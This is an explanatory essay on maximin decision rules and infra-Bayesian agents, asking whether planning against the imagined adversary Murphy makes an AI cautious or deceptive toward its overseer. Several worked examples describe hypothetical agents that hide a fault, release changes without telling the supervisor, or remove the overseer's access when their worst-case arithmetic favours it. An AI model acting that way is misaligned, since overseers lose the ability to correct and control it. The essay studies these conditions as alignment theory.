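# Maximin and infra-Bayesian agents: does planning for the worst make an AI cautious or deceptive?

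## Worst-case decision rules and infra-Bayesian agents

Maximin is a rule for making decisions when the odds are unclear. The agent works out the lowest expected payoff that its information allows for each option, then picks the option for which this is highest. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning agents that follow this rule. AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent learns from experience, but it plans as if an adversary nicknamed Murphy controlled everything it has not been able to learn.

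Suppose such an agent has a human supervisor who reads its reports, corrects its mistakes and can switch it off. The agent cannot predict the supervisor exactly. It might check with the supervisor before every risky step, because the worst outcome of going ahead alone is a disaster. Or it might withhold its reports or disable the switch, because the worst thing the supervisor could do is also very bad. Maximin can lead to either behavior, depending on how the agent's uncertainty is described, so that description matters at least as much as the rule.

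These agents are still mostly theoretical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version, which handles small problems such as choosing between two slot machines. Neither the theory nor that program describes today's language models.

### Ambiguity and the lower expectation

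A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The expected value of a bet is its average payoff weighted by probability, so a 30% chance of $100 has an expected value of $30. A Bayesian agent keeps one distribution over everything it is unsure about, revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

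Sometimes an agent has no good reason to settle on one probability distribution. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this condition from ordinary risk in 1921, and it is now called Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 for correctly naming the colour of the next ball drawn. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify this preference for both colours, because it would require red and black each to have a chance below one half in that urn, and the two chances must add up to one.

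A set of distributions can justify it. A credal set contains every distribution that the agent treats as admissible, with no weights to mark some of them as likelier than others. The lower expectation of a payoff f, given a credal set C, is the smallest expected value anywhere in the set:

E_C(f) = min over θ in C of E_θ(f)

Here θ stands for one distribution in the set, and E_θ(f) is the ordinary expected value of f under it. For Ellsberg's second urn, C contains every chance of red from 0 to 1. The lower expectation of a bet on red is $0, because the urn might be all black, and the same is true of a bet on black, because it might be all red. Either bet on the first urn is worth $50. If the agent learns that the second urn holds at most 25 red balls, the set shrinks to chances of red between 0 and 1/4. A bet on black from that urn is then worth at least $75, so the agent switches to it.

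By definition, a credal set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. It is also closed, meaning it includes its boundary, so a worst member always exists. Requiring convexity doesn't change the worst-case expected value, because a mixture's expected value lies between those of the distributions it combines.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has written a software change and can either release it at once or ask its supervisor first, which takes time. The agent knows only that the chance the change is sound lies between 0.5 and 0.9. A Bayesian agent that spreads its belief evenly over that range treats that chance as 0.7, the midpoint.

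| Option | Payoff if sound | Payoff if faulty | Expected value at 0.7 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Ask first | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The Bayesian agent releases and the maximin agent asks, but this result assumes that asking is safe. Suppose the agent is also unsure how the supervisor will respond. A sensible reply leaves the payoff at 6, an alarmed supervisor who cancels the project leaves it at 0, and the probability of a sensible reply lies between 0.4 and 1. The lower expectation of asking falls to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, below the 5 for releasing. With the same decision rule but a different credal set, the maximin agent now releases without telling anyone.

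Infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents often make the same choice, and when they disagree, the difference is sometimes more in how they learn than in what they choose. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism reset both probabilities before every play. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of 0.4. A Bayesian agent with an even prior over the ranges does the same, though one that started out convinced of 0.7 against 0.4 would play the first. Unlike a Bayesian agent, the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second machine even after the first had paid better for a long time, because the mechanism might be hostile and might make the first machine look attractive only until the agent switches to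 it. This reasoning is correct on the stated assumptions, but it is also how a suspicious person reasons about a colleague who has so far behaved well.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s, treating the choice of a statistical procedure as a game against nature. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it, showing that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if maximising a lower expectation over some credal set. The two most important conditions concern mixtures of options. The first is that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed payoff must not reverse the preference between them. The second is aversion to ambiguity, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options never minds hedging by mixing them. Ellsberg's second urn shows why hedging helps. A person who lets a fair coin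 decide whether to bet on red or black has an expected payoff of $50 whatever the urn contains, although each bet taken alone has a lower expectation of zero.

### A true world outside the hypotheses

Alignment theorists want such rules for a different reason. They would like to prove how an AI system will behave over a long period in a world that its designers cannot fully describe. The classical proofs assume that the true world is one of the hypotheses the agent starts with. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. They say that the agent's prior, its starting distribution over hypotheses, has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true world some positive probability. However small that probability is, a Bayesian agent's predictions about the course of action it is following will eventually match what happens.

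Without the grain of truth, anything from mild error to lasting failure is possible. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an agent that watches coin flips and believes they come from one coin with an unknown, constant bias. After h heads in n flips, it puts the chance that the next flip lands heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles near one half, which is serviceable even though the hypothesis is false. The forecast does worse when the flips come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the first seven flips the agent has seen five heads and puts the chance of heads at 6/9, or two thirds, just before a block of eight tails. By the end of that block it favours tails, but the next sixteen flips are heads, and the agent is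 wrong for longer with each new block.

Gelb argues that any agent in the real world lacks the grain of truth, because the world is too complicated and contains the agent. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, but a full description of a world that includes the agent cannot be simpler than the agent. People and institutions raise the same difficulty. If an overseer has a perfect model of the agent, the agent cannot also have a perfect model of the overseer, because that model would contain a perfect model of the agent itself. Kosoy objected to Bayesian agents on computational grounds in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that they have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity" and that this belief is wrong.

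A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can find out that a hypothesis is true without being able to compute it. Suppose a hidden function takes in a network and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general, but one query is enough to identify the function. Given a network in which everything connects to everything, the first function returns the size of the whole network and the second returns 1. The reply in the same discussion accepted the example but denied that it generalises, because nobody has a list of hypotheses that people could write down in practice, that an agent could feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and it shifts the argument from logical impossibility to a practical point that is hard to dispute.

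Gelb also turns the problem into a betting game. Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes. It asks a player one of them, and the player may bet on the answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, gives each question even odds and assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he values a bet at 5 cents. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one he gets wrong. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1). Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, puts no probability on how Omega picks the question. Her credal set includes the picks that make Bob lose, so the lower expectation of any bet is negative and she declines.

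Bob could avoid his losses by coming to believe that Omega's choice of question depends on which answers he is about to get wrong, though Gelb thinks that is an odd causal belief for a Bayesian to hold. Ingrid's policy makes her give up 5 cents every round if Omega was in fact tossing a coin to choose the question.

### Laws and Murphy

Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa (2020), first set out the theory in full in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They have since marked its notation as obsolete and refer newcomers to Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, whose symbols appear below.

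An agent's policy, written π, specifies an action after every possible history of actions and observations. In the classical theory, a hypothesis describes an environment, which together with a policy yields one probability distribution over everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a law, written Λ, which together with a policy yields a credal set, Λ(π), without specifying which distribution in the set is the true one.

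Suppose a conservation group has to decide each year whether to protect a tiger population from poachers. With protection, the yearly chance of extinction is 0.06. Without it, the chance depends on how well the tigers can move between habitats, which nobody can measure, so the group knows only that it lies between 0.08 and 0.2. The group's model is a law because it attaches this range to the choice of doing nothing. If doing nothing is acceptable at 0.2, it is acceptable at every rate the law allows, even if the true rate varies from year to year for reasons no one in the group could model.

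Murphy is a way of picturing the minimum in the formula. The agent commits to a policy, then Murphy reads it in full and selects the distribution in Λ(π) that is worst for the agent. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name for whatever selects the worst case, and an agent that faces no actual adversary will do better than its guarantee. This leaves open whether real people could take Murphy's place. The order of play also suits problems about predictors, and *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) uses it for Newcomb's problem.

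AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Kosoy, in effect, why a Bayesian could not handle all this by averaging over the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered with the example of an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero. A law can fix those bits and leave the others entirely open, even to a pattern no computer could produce. An average over the law's distributions is itself a single distribution, so it gives definite odds for every bit, including the ones about which the agent knows nothing. The agent will act on those odds even though they may be badly wrong.

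An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over laws, written ζ. Like an ordinary Bayesian, it averages over the laws by weight, but it takes the worst case within each one. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 under one law and between 0.1 and 0.3 under another, and the agent gives each law a weight of one half. A bet that pays 1 on heads is then worth ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.35. If the agent instead took the worst case across both laws, the bet would be worth 0.1. The designer can therefore put a given uncertainty either in the prior over laws or inside a single law, and the choice greatly affects how pessimistic the agent is.

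Aryal and colleagues measured that difference. They built worlds with two slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better machine was also a trap that occasionally gave a reward of −1000. Their infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine was better but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The table gives each agent's median total regret, which is how far it fell short of a player who knew the true world.

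| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian agent with the right prior does at least as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in dangerous worlds and much better in safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent is useful when the prior underestimates the danger, which is the case that worries people in alignment. But it does worse in every safe world because it doesn't use the better machine.

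### Low regret against every law

Regret is the measure of whether an agent has learned. Gelb works with losses instead of payoffs, so the worst case is a maximum and the agent tries to make it small. With losses between 0 and 1, and payoff equal to 1 minus loss, the choices come out the same. Write W(π, Λ) for the worst expected loss of policy π under law Λ, that is, the maximum of E_θ(L) over all θ in Λ(π), where L is the loss. The regret of π against Λ is then

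Reg(π, Λ) = W(π, Λ) − min over π′ of W(π′, Λ)

The second term is what the best policy for Λ would lose against a Murphy constrained only by Λ. Regret therefore always compares two worst cases, so an agent can have zero regret and still do poorly if the law allows Murphy to choose bad enough outcomes.

A policy learns a collection of laws if its regret against each of them shrinks to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. A patient agent can explore, accepting some early losses to find out what Murphy cannot do. This fails when the world contains traps, because a single experiment may then be a mistake from which the agent can never recover. How much of this applies to learning about an overseer is a separate problem.

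In *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025), Gelb shows that if any policy can learn a given list of laws, then the policy that minimises the prior-weighted worst-case loss also learns them, provided the prior gives every law on the list some weight. An agent that minimises this loss therefore needs no special procedure for learning where learning is possible. To see why, suppose that the minimising policy kept a regret of at least r against some law, however patient it became. Its average regret over the prior would then always be at least r times the weight of that law. But the average regret of the policy that learns the list tends to zero, so that policy would eventually have a lower average loss than the minimising policy, which is a contradiction.

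A sequence-guessing game shows how low regret helps an agent when the true world is not among its hypotheses. The agent tries to guess each digit in a string of zeros and ones before seeing it. The true string has a 1 at every position that is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. It begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every fourth digit is 0 because its position is a multiple of 4.

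Suppose a classical agent's hypotheses cover all strings that can be generated by a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal settings and possibly some randomness in how it moves between them. The square-free string is not one of these strings. Any policy with low regret on all these hypotheses can be modified to guess the opposite of the next square-free digit whenever the digits so far match the square-free string. This adds almost nothing to the agent's regret on any hypothesis, because no finite-state machine is likely to follow that string for long. On the square-free string itself, however, the agent gets every digit wrong, even though the digits follow a simple pattern. Nobody expects a real system to fail in quite this way, but the example shows that low regret on an agent's hypotheses does not guarantee any minimum performance outside them.

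The infra-Bayesian agent also uses finite-state machines, but some of their states are labeled "free", and in those states Murphy can choose any digit. Under one of the resulting laws, every fourth digit is 0 and the rest are free. The best policy for this law guesses 0 at every fourth position. Murphy knows the policy and can make all the other guesses wrong, so the best worst-case score is one digit in four.

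Suppose this agent has a policy with low regret against every such law and is shown the square-free string. If it got clearly fewer than a quarter of the digits right in the long run, a Murphy bound by the simple law would produce this string, because the string obeys that law and Murphy can see from the policy that the agent would score poorly on it. The agent's worst case under the law would then be well below one in four, so its regret against the law would be large, which contradicts the assumption of low regret. The agent therefore gets at least about a quarter of the digits right, even though none of its laws describes this world completely.

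This guarantees only that the agent's total score will be as high as if it had learned to guess 0 at the fourth positions, not that it will learn to do so. An agent that always guessed 1 would be wrong at every fourth position but would still score about 61%, because that share of numbers is square-free. Some readers find this unsatisfying. The reply is that the score is what matters, and that in some environments a wrong guess at one position might make others easier to predict, so requiring correct guesses at the fourth positions would sometimes lower the total score.

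The agent starts by guessing more or less at random and is sometimes right, which could not happen if Murphy were wholly unconstrained. When it guesses 0 at every fourth position, it keeps being right, although Murphy knows its policy and would have made those guesses wrong if he could. The agent therefore gives more weight to laws that constrain Murphy at those positions. It acts on the pattern while the pattern holds but is ready to drop it, because it never quite rules out that Murphy is building up false confidence to exploit later.

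### Updating without forgetting what might have happened

An agent that plans everything in advance does not need a rule for revising its beliefs, because its policy already covers every contingency. A usable agent has to revise its beliefs as it goes, which is awkward with credal sets. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, which is the obvious method, it can abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, even though it has learned nothing that the plan did not foresee.

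Diffractor and Vanessa show the problem with a coin. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says; when the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". After tails, the agent should clearly say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in the other environment. What it should say after heads depends on the expected payoffs of the two complete plans:

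| Plan after heads (after tails, say "tails") | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

So before the toss, the agent plans to say "tails" in either event. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave that a probability of one half, so updating by Bayes' rule does not favor either one. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in the other environment, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in the other. Since each word has a worst case of 0, the agent is now indifferent between them, although it had a firm preference before the toss.

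What went missing is the payoff from the branch that did not happen. If the coin had landed tails, the plan would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, and each amount had a probability of one half, so these branches contributed 0.5 and 0.25 to the original totals. The infra-Bayesian update keeps those contributions. Each member of the agent's set becomes a distribution with two numbers attached: a scale λ, which records how probable the member made what the agent has seen, and an offset b, which records the expected payoff from the branches now ruled out. The member values a payoff f at

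λ × E_μ(f) + b

where μ is its distribution over what can still happen. In the example λ is 0.5 for both environments, and b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in the first and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in the second. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The lower expectations are 0.25 and 0.5 again, as they were before the toss, and the agent sticks to its plan. A final step rescales all the values so that a sure payoff of 0 counts as 0 and a sure payoff of 1 counts as 1, which leaves the ranking alone. When the set has only one member, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993, and the newer work joined it to a theory of learning.

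When an agent that updates in this way meets something it had thought unlikely, such as an inspection, it still counts what its policy would have earned if no inspector had come. It treats the inspector as it would have chosen to beforehand, rather than making a new plan.

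## What the imagined adversary assumes about other people

An infra-Bayesian agent plans against an imagined adversary, Murphy, who controls much of what the agent's overseers might do. This seems to imply that the agent will distrust the people around it, treat them as enemies, hide things from them and strike first where it can. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "adversary" means, and people who discuss these agents use the word in at least four ways.

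### Four kinds of adversary

In the mathematics, Murphy is only a way to compute a minimum. When a reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction tried to reason about Murphy as a cunning agent, the reply was that Murphy personifies one step in an equation, and that picturing a real foe leads people to confuse very different hypotheses. Another reader asked whether planning for the best case would work just as well. Kosoy answered that the theory uses the worst case because it gives the agent a guaranteed minimum, and that best-case planning offers nothing comparable. An agent that uses Murphy this way considers a range of things its overseer might do and looks for a policy that holds up across that range, without having any opinion of her.

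An agent can also believe that the world is hostile, which is an ordinary judgement of probability that a pessimistic Bayesian could make. David Matolcsi's *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023) presents Murphy as a "malevolent deity", and readers can easily mistake this for a belief the agent holds. An agent that did believe the world was hostile would expect harm from its overseer and would be willing to bet on it.

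A zero-sum opponent, such as the other player in a game of chess, gains exactly what the agent loses. The agent has nothing to bargain over with such an opponent and no reason to trust what they say. Keeping the opponent ignorant and limiting their options can only help the agent. An agent that treated its overseer as a zero-sum opponent would have sound reasons to use secrecy and force.

A real overseer is a person with her own goals. She may get in the agent's way without meaning it harm, her goals may overlap with the agent's, and her behavior may depend on how the agent treats her.

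A made-up example shows how much the choice between these readings matters. An agent finds a fault in its work. If it patches the fault on its own, the outcome is worth 4 to it. If it tells the overseer, she either helps with a proper repair, worth 8 to the agent, or shuts the project down, worth 2.

| "Adversary" read as | What the agent supposes about the overseer | Value of telling her | Choice |
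|---|---|---|---|
| A way to compute a minimum | She helps with a probability between 0.6 and 1 | 5.6 | Tell her |
| A hostile world | She helps with probability 0.1 | 2.6 | Patch alone |
| A zero-sum opponent | She does whatever is worst for the agent | 2 | Patch alone |
| A person with her own goals | She prefers a repair to a shutdown | 8 | Tell her |

The maximin agent in the top row tells the overseer about the fault, as the agent that understands her goals does, but only because she usually helps under its law. If the law allowed the probability that she helps to fall below one third, telling her would be worth less than 4 and the agent would patch the fault alone. The bottom row does not always favour openness either, because an overseer who wants the project to succeed may still think that a shutdown is the best way to protect it.

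### From Murphy to the overseer

The argument that the agent will treat people as enemies uses "adversary" in two senses. The agent plans against an adversary only in that it computes a minimum, but the conclusion requires a zero-sum opponent. To support that conclusion, someone would have to show that the agent's laws leave the overseer free to do serious harm and that the agent can reduce this harm by acting against her. Sometimes both are true, but neither follows from the use of maximin.

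Murphy's preferences also don't describe any real person well, because they are defined as the reverse of the agent's. Suppose two agents have the same overseer and the same uncertainty about her plans. The first scores points if a dam gets built, so its worst case is that she blocks the dam. The second scores points if the dam doesn't get built, so its worst case is that she builds it. She can't be planning both, so these worst cases reflect what each agent stands to lose and aren't evidence about her.

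If the agent's payoff is supposed to be whatever its user wants, the user cannot be a zero-sum opponent, since she would have to oppose her own wishes. But the agent does not know exactly what she wants. Roger Dearnaley asks in *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?* (2023) whether Murphy, the imagined adversary, would then pick the most pessimistic reading of human values that the evidence still allows. He also asks whether such an agent would try to learn more about those values, to narrow Murphy's choices, or would decide that learning more is pointless because it will end up in the worst case anyway.

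Whether a maximin agent asks the user what they want depends on how much each plan is worth under each reading of the user's wishes. Suppose there are two readings, each with a plan worth 10 if that reading is right and 0 if it is wrong. A compromise plan is worth 4 under both. Asking gets a truthful answer but subtracts 1 from the result, so it guarantees 9, and the agent asks. Now suppose that under the second reading the user wants something barely attainable, so the best plan for it is worth only 3, and that the compromise is also worth 3 under both readings. Asking now yields 9 under the first reading and 2 under the second. Since that worst case of 2 is below the 3 guaranteed by the compromise, the agent doesn't ask, although the answer might have gained it 6 points. If the designer instead makes the two readings separate laws with equal weight, asking is worth 5.5 on average against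 3 for the compromise, so the agent asks. These examples assume that the agent knows which human is its user, a question that formal methods for identifying the user try to settle.

### Laws under which nothing helps

A natural worry is that one terrible possibility will dominate the agent's planning. A reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction gave the example of an agent choosing between slot machines in a world where a meteor might kill it. The reader wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor and keep choosing between the machines.

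Under the theory, an agent can usually ignore a possible catastrophe that would be equally bad whatever it chose. Suppose the agent is choosing between two machines in a game. It gives 95% weight to a law under which the game runs normally and 5% to a law under which anything might happen, including a catastrophic meteor strike. With made-up payoffs, let the better machine be worth 0.6 under the normal law and the other 0.4. Under the second law, every choice has a worst case of 0. The better machine is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 overall and the other 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the agent chooses the better machine, as it would have without the second law. A meteor that made everything wonderful forever would also leave the choice unchanged, because it would add the same amount to every option.

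The reader objected that even someone about to die might find some things worth doing, such as saying goodbye to their family, so the meteor does not make all actions equal. Suppose a day of goodbyes is worth 0.1 with or without a meteor. Under the 95–5 split, the agent still plays the better machine. But if a single law covers both the normal game and the meteor, gambling is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent spends every day saying goodbye.

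The most frightening hypothesis about an overseer, that she will ruin everything whatever the agent does, has no effect on the agent's behaviour, because under it no action, including an attack on her, would achieve anything. The hypotheses that do affect behaviour are those under which the harm depends on what the agent does. Under one, for example, she ruins everything unless the agent keeps secrets from her, and under another she ruins everything unless it is open with her. If the stakes are equal, the agent acts on whichever hypothesis its prior gives more weight. Maximin doesn't favour secrecy over openness, so an agent that turns out secretive does so because of its prior.

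Another reader worried about resources. If Murphy needs energy to do damage, a worst-case planner might burn all the energy it can find, just to keep it out of Murphy's hands. The reply worked through the algebra for an agent with two laws. Under the ordinary law, living normally is worth 1. Under the hostile law, which has weight p, Murphy can use any leftover energy to reduce that to 0. If burning the energy is worth u under either law, living normally is better whenever

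1 − p > u

With u = 0.3, the agent burns the energy only if it gives the hostile law a weight above 0.7. The reply added that the agent would more likely live normally and start burning energy if things began to go badly. But if a single law covers both cases, the agent burns the energy at once, because 0.3 is better than a worst case of 0. The same arithmetic applies if the resource is the overseer's access to the agent, and in that case the argument that the agent will treat people as enemies is serious. How strong it is depends on how much weight the hostile law has and how much the agent would lose by cutting the overseer off.

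### Unknown and unknowable

Kosoy gave a general answer to the charge of pessimism after a reader pointed out that, in the worst case, anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody sensible plans around this. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. One of its laws can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent will learn that law and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things it could never find out. Kosoy compared this to proving theorems from axioms, where one can rely only on what holds in every model of the axioms, including the least convenient one.

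Other readers doubted that the agent would be so sensible. One imagined an agent that understands all of physics except for one particle. If a badly secured computer processed data about that particle, the agent would suppose that the particle had planted a hostile superintelligence on the computer, and might blow up the laboratory. The reply was that the agent starts with a prior over many laws, so it never begins from total ignorance. This is right if the prior gives decent weight to a law that rules out particles doing this. Otherwise, the agent might well behave as the reader feared.

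Human beings are a harder case than strokes or particles, because an agent cannot perfectly model an overseer as complex as itself. Murphy will therefore always control some of her behaviour. The agent can still hope to learn some regularity in her conduct, for instance that she has never punished an honest report. Kosoy's answer is reassuring about overseers only to the extent that such regularities cover the actions the agent has most reason to fear from them.

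Matolcsi does not think the distinction between assuming the worst and planning for it matters much, because an agent that acts as if it assumes the worst does, for practical purposes, assume it. Matolcsi made this point while criticising the monotonicity principle, an awkward consequence of one version of the theory under which an agent acts as if no event were bad.

Bets show a clear difference between planning for the worst and believing in it. Suppose the chance that an overseer cancels a project lies between 0.1 and 0.6. A ticket that pays $1 if she cancels has a lower expectation of 10 cents, and one that pays $1 if she doesn't has a lower expectation of 40 cents. A pessimist who puts the chance of cancellation at 0.6 would pay up to 60 cents for the first ticket and 40 for the second. The maximin agent would pay far less than 60 cents for the first, because the worst case for that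 bet is that she behaves well. Matolcsi similarly says, in answers to readers' questions, that an infra-Bayesian agent may refuse both sides of a bet at even odds.

The difference disappears once the agent has something to lose. Suppose the project pays the agent $1 unless she cancels it, so that the project is worth 40 cents in the worst case. Adding the ticket that pays on cancellation makes $1 certain, so the ticket is worth 60 cents to the agent, exactly what the pessimist would pay. More generally, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if the agent can randomise and the range of her behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent does, some maximin policy is also the best reply to a single distribution in the set. Someone who saw only that decision could not tell the maximin agent from a Bayesian who expects the worst.

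Matolcsi is therefore right about most situations that matter for oversight, because an agent under supervision nearly always has something at stake. But the maximin agent's apparent opinion of the overseer changes with its interests, while the pessimist's is always low. The maximin agent acts as if she will make whichever choice is worse for it, whether that is cancelling the project or continuing it. A designer who wants the agent to be less suspicious of her could therefore change what it stands to lose as well as what it knows about her.

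### Maximin as a model of paranoia

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that maximin is too paranoid in one way and not paranoid enough in another. He was commenting on Oliver Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025), an essay about how people behave when clever adversaries control much of their information. The essay starts with the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer less, and owners of good cars withdraw until only bad cars are for sale. An inspection should solve the problem, but in Habryka's version the salesman also owns the inspection company and the agency that certifies the inspectors.

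Ngo thinks Bayesian agents have no natural way to represent an adversary who can hurt them in ways they cannot model. Maximin, which chess engines also use, makes an agent quite paranoid, but Ngo sees two drawbacks. Nobody has an elegant way to reduce the paranoia, a problem addressed by work on adjustable pessimism. Maximin also considers only the moves on its list, so it doesn't address the central fear: "what if your adversary does something that you didn't even think of?"

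A commenter objected that Bayesian methods handle the used-car market well, since the buyer knows what the seller is lying about and lacks only the evidence to catch the lie. Another participant sided with Ngo, arguing that nobody can form an accurate hypothesis about an opponent smarter than they are. Ngo accepted the objection for simple markets but said that in a central case of paranoia, the adversary has also shaped what the victim believes about the adversary's methods. Chess would qualify only if, for example, the opponent had been spying on the player's preparation. Habryka agreed with most of this but saw no need for Knightian uncertainty, because a smarter adversary with very many possible points of attack would be enough. Ngo replied that having many points to defend is like having a long border whose location is known, whereas paranoid people do not know where the border is.

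Ngo seems to me right about chess engines but only partly right about infra-Bayesian agents. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to imagine each hostile act to be protected against it, because its laws can leave some things unspecified, as in the game with the square-free string. But if every law in the prior rules out something that a real adversary can do, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent gets no warning. The reader who raised the stroke example made much the same point in 2020, that an agent whose hypotheses leave out some possibilities doesn't know the true worst case either.

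Human paranoia also differs from maximin in how it treats other people. Habryka's follow-up, *Diagonalization* (2025), lists three responses to a deceptive environment: blinding oneself to information, getting rid of the sources of deception, and acting unpredictably. All three are aimed at particular people. In Habryka's account, the most intense paranoia usually follows a betrayal by someone close, such as a long-term ally. A maximin agent can be wary of an overseer who has never betrayed anyone, because its law doesn't specify what she will do. It has reason to remove her only if doing so improves its worst case. Often it would not, because the agent may face something worse without her help.

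### Murphy and entropy

Dearnaley offers a different defence of pessimism, in which Murphy stands for disorder. An agent that misunderstands the world adds noise to its plans, and noise usually makes the results worse. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value also tends to pick one it has overestimated, which is called the optimizer's curse. People have already arranged most everyday surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change to a city or a human body nearly always does harm.

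This supports pessimism only down to a certain level. If disorder goes on long enough, it brings any environment to an equilibrium, where further random changes make it neither better nor worse on average. Some states are worse than this equilibrium. As Dearnaley points out, random guessing on a quiz with five options per question scores 20%, so someone scoring less would do better by adding some randomness. A minefield left over from a war is worse than a wasteland, and a shower of meteorites would improve it by setting off some of the mines. Infra-Bayesian Murphy does not stop at the equilibrium and will choose the minefield if the law allows it, so Dearnaley thinks "Satan" would have been a better name.

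Dearnaley's proposed repair, which he calls Meso-Bayesianism, sets the utility of the equilibrium at zero and has Murphy push every outcome towards zero, from above or below. Murphy would then help an agent trying to prevent a catastrophe, because a catastrophe also takes work to bring about and is easy to disrupt. Dearnaley says he does not know how this would affect the theory's proofs.

The repair would greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose an option's expected value lies anywhere between −5 and 2. Infra-Bayesian Murphy would choose the worst distribution, so the agent would value the option at −5. A credal set contains all mixtures of its members, so some distribution in it has an expected value of 0, and the repaired Murphy would choose that one. The agent would then prefer this option to a certain loss of 0.5, even though it might lose 5. An option ranging from −0.1 to 9 would also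 count as 0, so the agent would be indifferent between it and the first option.

The original Murphy prepares an agent for hostile people better than entropy does. Dearnaley says that states worse than the equilibrium seldom arise by chance and usually require someone working against human interests, as in a war. An agent that models everyone around it as noise would be unprepared for such a person. Replacing Murphy with entropy would also make some agents more dangerous to a well-meaning overseer. An agent that rated life under supervision as worse than disorder would expect random sabotage to improve matters, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent would still have to consider that sabotage might make things worse.

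## When worst-case planning makes an agent cautious

Suppose an agent can repeat a familiar procedure that it knows is worth 0.5, or try a new one that could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The lower expectation of the new procedure is 0, so a maximin agent repeats the old one. A Bayesian agent with an even prior over the range values both at 0.5 and would switch for any added reward, however small. The maximin agent would repeat the old procedure even if the new one's range were 0.49 to 1.

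A maximin agent compares actions only by their lowest possible values, so it doesn't avoid an action just because it is new. If a familiar procedure is worth 0.3 and a new one is worth between 0.35 and 1, the agent chooses the new one. Maximin produces caution in the everyday sense, a preference for well-tested actions, only when the well-tested action has the better worst case.

Over ten rounds, the agent could also try the new procedure once and keep it if it works well. Suppose its value is fixed at either 0 or 1, and one trial reveals which. If a single law covers both cases, a trial guarantees only 4.5 in total, because the first round may yield nothing, while the familiar procedure guarantees 5. The agent therefore never tries the new procedure, even with more rounds. If the two cases are separate laws with equal weight, a trial is worth ½ × 4.5 + ½ × 10 = 7.25, which is more than 5,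 so the agent explores.

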